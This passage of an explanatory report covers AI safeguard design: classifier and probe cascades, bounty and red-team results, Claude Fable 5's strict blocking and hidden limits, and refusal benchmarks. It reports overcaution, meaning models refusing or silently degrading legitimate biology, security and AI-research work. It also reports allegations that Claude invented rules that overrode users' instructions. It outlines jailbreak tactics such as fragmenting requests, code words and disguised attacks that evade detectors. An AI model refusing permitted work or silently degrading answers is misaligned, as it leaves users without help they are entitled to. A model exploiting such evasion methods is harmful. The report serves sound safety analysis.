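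added cost ≈ a(N + M) / (bN + cM).

In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, N was about 19,300 and M about 600, so nearly all of the added cost came from reading the user's input a second time. This cost estimate is based on the prices Anthropic charges its customers and does not measure computing power.

### How human attackers fared

Automated attacks are a weak test because human attackers adapt. Before building the version described above, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it by the company's estimate. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No participant got answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's on more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were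 combined.

But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so this result comes from a system too restrictive to release. The later CBRN version, which had a 1.74% false positive rate, did even better against a sample of the same attempts. That evidence is limited because the attackers had targeted the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the later version.

About 16% of the attempts in the sample succeeded against a helpful-only model, and 14% succeeded against one with safety training. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is surprisingly low, since a helpful-only model should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers often no longer contained the forbidden information.

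In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

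Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, which a novice weapon-maker could not easily judge, and the company left the classifiers unchanged for all seven days. But real attackers can take longer than that.

### Checking the question and answer together

The two original classifiers worked separately, and attackers learned to exploit this by splitting requests into fragments that looked harmless individually, or by having the model answer in code words that only someone who had read the prompt could understand.

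Such disguises make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A jailbreak can therefore succeed and still give poor help. The difference between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's competence less.

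The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. It needed no new training method because the existing input classifier already did this well. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now checked the output.

To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front. This first stage, about a third of the size of the second, checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones. A false alarm at this stage wastes some computing power but does not refuse anyone, so its threshold can be low. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the large classifier costs 1, the two stages together cost about

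1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

of which the first stage accounts for 77%. The measured saving was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from the updated second-stage classifier and more efficient software. The design also has a weakness, which is that the larger classifier never checks an attack that the first stage misses.

### A probe on the model's activations

The first stage was now the main expense, and the researchers replaced it with something that costs almost nothing. The model has already computed its activations, so a detector that uses them does not have to read the conversation again. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the t-th token,

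p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers, W the weights and b a constant. The vector W is a direction in activation space, like the refusal direction in the previous section, but the probe only measures how far the activations lie along it and leaves the model unchanged.

In the researchers' example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

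Simple probes make jumpy judgements, and in this system one bad judgement can end a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. They also weighted the training penalty at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

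Training weights the positions because a harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same words. If every position counted equally, the probe would learn to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. With the weights, positions that the probe scores as harmless barely count, so it can give an innocent opening a low score even if the answer later turns harmful. A high harm score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

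The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract CBRN information. With each detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small first-stage classifier and almost as few as the large one. It also made different mistakes from the external classifiers, whose mistakes resembled each other more, so it is useful to combine with them.

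The final system therefore combines their scores. The probe checks everything and escalates an exchange if its score passes a threshold. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then scores the exchange, and the decision depends on

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Suppose the system blocks any combined score above 0, and a toxicology question gets a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, so the answer continues. If the classifier score is −1 instead, the combined score is 0.65 and the system blocks the answer, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

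In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges, or 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### Four versions compared

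Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows compute relative to the earlier two-classifier design, which is set at 100.

| Version | Model it guarded | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
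|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe with combined score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusal rate, but used more compute. Both versions had thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, so a looser or stricter threshold does not explain the improvement. The exchange classifier checks the answer alongside the question, which gives it information that neither of the old classifiers had. The two-stage cascade then reduced the compute needed and left the vulnerability and refusal rates almost unchanged.

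The last step looks different. The vulnerability rate and the cost fell again, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%.

Some of the extra refusals may come from the probe, which flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. They may also be unrelated to the method, because the two versions guarded different models with different users. The test on recorded attacks is better evidence that the combination is an improvement. With refusals on WildChat held at 0.1%, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the mixing weight using the same attacks they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

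The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. At the earliest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have produced between one and two, so the table is not enough evidence that the final version is more robust than the cascade.

Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the money towards universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, so comparing the rates across campaigns probably understates how well the later versions performed.

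Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks on the earliest version had done so, taking an average of 27 hours each by the participants' own estimates.

### Why the earlier system has two refusal rates

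In 2025, Anthropic reported that its first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but the table gives 0.073% for the same design. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at 0.073% a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about four extra refusals instead of 19. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their methods suggest several reasons.

The researchers rebuilt the system instead of reusing the old one. The new version covered all CBRN weapons, which should have raised refusals, since the broad version from 2025 had a refusal rate of 1.74%, but the thresholds probably outweighed this effect. In 2025 the researchers had accepted up to 0.5% more refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5% more on single-turn ones, while the rebuilt system had to stay at 0.1%. A tighter limit also lets more attacks through, so the 13 vulnerabilities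 in the table don't measure the 2025 system's robustness.

The two figures also use different units. The older one comes from a sample of conversations, and the newer one is the share of production queries refused in the first week of use. If a filter blocks one query in a conversation of ten, the refusal rate for that conversation is 100% by the first method and 10% by the second.

Anthropic's headline claim in its January 2026 post is an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one. The drop is about 32% when measured against the rebuilt version in the researchers' table.

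### How far the results extend

All four versions guard against CBRN weapons, a subject that most users never raise, so a low refusal rate is much easier to achieve than in a field such as computer security. The stricter classifiers on Claude Fable 5 refused far more. The rates also depend on who uses Claude, and a service for chemists would have a higher refusal rate with the same filter.

Anthropic designed the classifiers, ran the bounty programmes, wrote the grading system and measured the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but reviewers do not repeat months of attack testing.

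Outside testers have been more successful than the bounty hunters. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding them in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). They are getting harder to find, though. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, according to the institute's figures in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

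### Google's probes and OpenAI's topic filter

Google has published comparable work on cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that check what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini. They compared their probes with prompted classifiers, which are ordinary Gemini models instructed to judge each request. The table gives percentage error rates for the probe they chose for further study and two of the prompted classifiers.

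| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

Pro flagged half as many harmless security requests as Flash but missed nearly twice as many short attacks, so choosing between them mostly means trading one kind of error for the other. On each measure, the probe matched whichever model did better, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it did worse on ordinary coding prompts and missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

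These last results are a reason for caution about Anthropic's claim, in a January 2026 post, that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. The results show that disguised requests can get past a detector of this kind, but they do not refute the claim, because Google's probes checked only the input and covered a different subject. Kramár and colleagues also write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

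The figures also depend on how the Google team weighted errors when setting thresholds. It counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security request less than half as heavily as a missed attack. The team reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging security work is acceptable, though a security engineer might weigh these errors differently.

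Long prompts caused a separate problem. An attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code has little effect on the average score over the whole prompt, and the simplest averaging probe missed 99% of such attacks. The chosen probe, which uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%. This method is close to Anthropic's smoothing. Relying on the highest score can cause false alarms because a long prompt offers many chances for one. One design that used the highest single-token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

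Google's two-stage system differs from Anthropic's in when it consults the larger model. The probe alone allows anything that scores below a lower threshold and blocks anything above an upper one, and a Gemini model decides the cases in between. Combining the probe with Gemini Flash in this way gave a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google's error rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because its test sets deliberately included difficult cases.

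OpenAI's system for GPT-5 also has two stages, but the first filters content by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether the content relates to biology, and related content goes to a second check that uses more compute. A biologist's ordinary questions would therefore routinely reach the second stage. Anthropic's probe detects signs of a jailbreak, so it can pass much of that work without a second check, although its higher error rate on scientific requests means that biologists are probably still checked disproportionately often.

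## Claude Fable 5: strict blocking, a weaker substitute and hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the same kind of two-stage classifiers, but trained them to block far more than its earlier ones. The release is the most complete public example of the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and serving users. Within a month, Anthropic admitted that it was blocking harmless requests, dropped a safeguard that users could not see, and switched the model off for everyone after the US government learned of a reported jailbreak.

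### One model in two versions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model weights. In April the company had released an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 those partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and everyone else received Fable 5 with extra classifiers.

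The classifiers react to four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Frontier AI development joined the list two days after launch, when a visible block replaced a hidden one.

The launch version blocked clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). It also blocked ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day.

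The biology block was even broader. Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might use the model for risky research that no list of weapons questions would cover, and because models had become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic's example was a gene therapy task in which a model predicts how a genetic change will affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

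### What happens after a flag

In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best model for general use, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. The API instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can write code to retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. In some other Claude products, the fallback is automatic and users cannot turn it off.

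These defaults affect how much a false alarm disrupts someone's work. Someone chatting in the app gets a somewhat weaker answer, while a program halfway through a long job may get no answer and stop. Benchmark scores show the same difference. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced a later version, reports that in two tests, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. In the other tests, an Opus model finished the task, and the score reflected its work.

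The loss from a fallback also depends on the task. The card compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8 on several tests of hacking skill. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| Causing at least a memory-safety crash in open-source software (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Reaching successive stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78 | 40 |
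| Building a complete exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4 | 8.8 |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at reproducing a known flaw but far worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. That favours fallback over refusal, because defenders still get much of the skill they need without most of the skill that makes Fable 5 dangerous. Penetration testers lose much more, because they have to build working attacks. Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards also apply unless Anthropic has approved the user for fewer restrictions, so the substitute may do less in practice than the table suggests.

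### How much ordinary use the blocks caught

Anthropic wrote in the card that it prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards. A company representative told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, but that Anthropic wanted to make the model generally accessible as soon as it safely could. Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

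According to the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback at all. The remaining share, under 5%, is hard to compare with the refusal rates in the previous section, which counted single queries. Suppose a session has 50 queries and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a flag. The chance of at least one flag in the session is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

So a figure near 5% per session could mean a much smaller rate per query. In practice, flags also cluster by subject. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions came from biologists and all 30 fell back, along with 10 others, the overall rate would be only 4%, but the biologists would have lost access to the model almost entirely.

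Fable 5's biology block was broad enough to catch a basic question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting Opus 4.8 instead. By the time the article appeared, the question received a normal answer. The article says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. One question can't show how often such mistakes happened, but a classifier that flags this one is reacting more to the subject than to any sign of danger.

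### How well the cyber blocks held

Anthropic aimed for its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. It promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. For testing, it wrote offensive cybersecurity tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and taking over a target system. It made them easy enough for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to complete in most cases, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

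In one test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 acted as the attacker. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete one of the shorter tasks, and could go back and try again whenever it hit a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5, with each model using its default safeguards. Anthropic thinks the 5% does not indicate a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

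The drop from 57% to 5% is a large improvement in resistance, but Fable 5 also had a much wider safety margin than earlier models. Without a false positive rate for each model on the same harmless requests, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from broader blocking.

The safeguards also blocked nearly all undisguised work. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A legitimate user doing similar work would therefore often lose access to the model partway through a task.

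Human testers produced more varied results. Many of them attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's rather than Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
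| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, later some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more on another method | One Firefox task and several simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
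| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful single request answered |

The bounty results are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Participants could not use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker could. Identity checks and the short running time kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself low. The 1,000 hours that Anthropic cited in its launch announcement went into the public contest against Opus 4.8, which used the same classifier but a different probe. That works out to an average of about 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, so many were probably not serious efforts at a long task.

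On single questions, Fable 5 resisted every public technique that the unnamed partner tried, but the UK institute's staff found a working method within hours. The results probably differed because the institute adapted its attack to these safeguards.

Anthropic puts more weight on long tasks because it sees sustained automated work as the route to widespread abuse. When the model launched, the institute was still testing and had made progress on long tasks but had not succeeded. The institute called its findings interim and cautioned against using the time it needed to judge Fable 5's relative robustness, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

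### Limits that users could not see

The card that Anthropic published on June 9 described another safeguard, meant to keep Fable 5 from helping others build frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests about pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model on many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. When the system detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, without notifying the user or switching to another model.

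The passage listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors push the model's activations in a chosen direction, as researchers have done with the refusal direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often as an add-on that a developer can attach to the main model when needed. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

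The company said it feared that Claude would speed up other developers whose models carry similar risks but lack comparable safeguards, but was uncertain how severe this danger was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people willing to break the terms.

Researchers objected at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests in the other blocked subjects. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

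Anthropic disclosed the limits on page 13 of the original card, which is more than 300 pages long, but would not have told users when the limits applied to them. The card also ruled out any switch to another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly says that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this.

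### The argument over hidden safeguards

When Anthropic made the block visible, it warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. One explanation is that visible blocks are easier to probe, because an attacker can see whether each attempt triggered the classifier and reword the request until it is no longer blocked. To remain secure, the developer also has to block requests that resemble harmful ones, even though most of these are harmless.

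A hidden limit gives an attacker less information. After a poor answer, a rival developer cannot tell whether the safeguard acted or the model failed, and finding out takes time and money. Anthropic can then aim the safeguard more narrowly and affect fewer legitimate users. An intervention rate of 0.03% is low even compared with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged in its December 2025 trial, although that trial covered a different subject and model.

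But each mistake does more damage when users can't see it. Researchers who get a notice can switch to another model, but without one they may build on degraded code for weeks. Users also can't report a mistake they don't notice. Customer complaints were among the reasons Anthropic later gave for loosening Fable's visible blocks, and a hidden safeguard would have prompted few specific complaints.

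Hidden limits also make users doubt many answers that the limits did not affect. Suppose a laboratory sends 10,000 requests about machine learning, of which 500 get bad answers for ordinary reasons and 30 get bad answers because of a hidden limit. The limit causes only about 6% of the 530 bad answers, but the laboratory cannot tell which ones, so it has reason to suspect all 530 and perhaps some answers that look good.

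Hidden limits can also make benchmark results misleading. Testers measuring how well a model does AI research would record a low score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it. If the fallback is visible, they can report how often it occurred and exclude those tasks. Critics quoted by Understanding AI feared that the limits would interfere with benchmarking and public-interest AI research. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned.

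Secrecy may also burden the wrong people. A well-funded competitor can run the same job on several models and notice that one consistently does worse. A university group with a small budget is less likely to notice this, although it poses less of the risk that worried Anthropic.

Developers have other ways to make probing harder. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A company that stores traffic can act against accounts that keep testing what gets blocked, but the policy is a drawback for businesses that do not want their data stored. The case for a hidden limit would be stronger if one leaked answer could cause a catastrophe. Helping a competitor train models faster does harm more gradually, which makes the loss of trust harder to justify.

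### A reported bypass and an 18-day suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the controls to the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

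The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on June 26.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards and had used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed the export controls after learning of the researchers' report.

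Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify the response. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably exist, and it warned that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

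These tests are good evidence that the specific results in the report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the method, which might have obtained more on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model could handle. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no capability unique to such models. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting the bypass as minor, and the account of what prompted the order comes from the company itself.

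Anthropic trained another classifier to resolve the dispute. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A single reported bypass therefore reduced users' access twice, first through the suspension and then through the stricter filter.

The suspension was much the larger loss. Both a fallback and the suspension left customers with Opus 4.8, so the two can be compared roughly by session. If use stayed constant and 5% of sessions involved a fallback, it would take

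18 / 0.05 = 360 days

for the classifiers to affect as many sessions as the suspension did. The true figure would be higher, since fewer than 5% of sessions were affected and many of those probably used Fable 5 for part of the time. A developer that loosens its safeguards to serve users better has to count the risk that a jailbreak will take the whole model away from them. But Fable 5 already had the strictest safeguards that Anthropic had ever used, and they did not prevent the suspension.

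### How later models loosened the blocks

Anthropic began to relax its cyber blocks within weeks. Claude Opus 5, released in July, also sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it does so less often than Fable 5 does. The biology update in August let Fable 5 answer many more questions about health and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, so professional biologists and drug developers gained much less.

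The largest change for security workers came in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. The safeguards let Fable 5.1 search software for vulnerabilities but still redirect requests to develop exploits, carry out penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws.

The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistakes. Part of the drop comes from a rule change. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searching for vulnerabilities, and once Anthropic permitted it, interventions would have fallen even if the detector had not improved. Anthropic says it also made the safeguards more precise, but the 60% figure does not separate the two effects.

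Two outside organisations and an automated system from Gray Swan, which ran the Fable 5 bug bounty with Anthropic, tested the new safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst attacks, but it can't be compared with Fable 5's 5% attack success rate.

The reported bypass behind the June dispute had mainly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, the new rules allowed its successor to do that for anyone who asked, though the demonstration code would still fall under the ban on exploits. The change supports Anthropic's claim that much of the blocked work was routine defence, but also means the original block withheld useful help from defenders for most of the summer.

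### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

The hidden limits lasted less than two days, but they shaped how people interpreted Claude's mistakes months later. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. KultureGeek reports in *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* that Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage to send his work to other companies' models. Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, accused Claude of quietly adding rules that ignored some of his users' preferences and of damaging a model that estimated IQ.

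Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported on November 29 that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team had denied the central charge, that the company trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed part of the behaviour to excessive caution and said that on very long tasks Claude can hold too rigidly to rules it has made for itself. He acknowledged that Anthropic had run hidden limits for the first two days after Fable 5's launch and called that a mistake.

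The company had also placed a new kind of limit on Fable 5.2, a later version. During training, it held back the model's progress in areas that could directly speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips and improving language-model architecture. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the limit does not secretly alter answers once the model is in use and does not affect general programming or ordinary machine-learning research.

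If that description is accurate, the arrangement avoids one of the problems with the June safeguard. Every user gets the same weaker ability, so a benchmark measures what users receive. But a researcher who gets a bad answer about chip code still cannot tell from the answer whether the limit caused it.

The allegations remain unproven. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, argued that isolated screenshots and exchanges do not show intent to sabotage. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, he also said that questioning a chatbot about its own behaviour proves nothing, because it will almost always apologise, even when it made the right choice. He still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI.

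The Keeper complaint also fits poorly with the limits Anthropic has acknowledged, because those concerned developing frontier language models and Keeper was building a matchmaking service. A model that overrides its instructions because of a rule it invented can do real damage, but this would not be evidence that its developer trained it to harm competitors.

A controlled comparison could test the charge that Claude sabotages AI research. Testers would give several models the same AI research tasks and equally difficult tasks in other fields, run each task many times, and have graders score the results without knowing which model produced them. If the charge is true, Claude should do unusually badly on the AI research tasks alone. Fable 5.2's acknowledged limit could produce the same pattern, so a fairer test would use Opus 5.5, which Arbus says showed the same over-caution without that change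 in its training.

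## What refusals cost users

Fable 5's broad biology block was one company's choice, and scientists it blocked could try other models. Three benchmarks published in 2026 compare how often different models refuse biological work, so the best evidence on what users lose when models refuse comes from biology. The benchmarks can give very different results for the same model, partly because they test different work and partly because they use different criteria for which refusals are correct.

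### The same task with different proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one task for three proteins. The first is a human protein with no safety flags. The second comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The third is a toxin, or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a target, and the three targets are EGFR (a human protein), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

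The researchers ran each prompt five times on 19 models in May 2026, and other language models judged the replies. The main measure, strict refusal, is the share of replies that decline or deflect the task. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models given identical prompts. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

| Model | Human proteins | Higher-risk pathogens | Toxins and tightly controlled organisms | All prompts |
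|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the work on human proteins. The other six (Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and the four Anthropic models) refused between 32% and 92%.

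Refusal rates also varied by task. Together, the Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein, 33.9% of those to design a molecule that binds to one, 48.3% of those to design a sequence and 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks beforehand by how directly someone could act on the results, and refusals largely followed that ranking. These proteins are all human, so a filter that reacted only to the names of dangerous organisms would not produce this pattern.

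Drug designers often chain several such steps in an automated pipeline, where one refusal can stop the whole run. If a project needed a structure prediction, a sequence design and a binder design, and refusals at each step were independent, the chance of getting through all three would be

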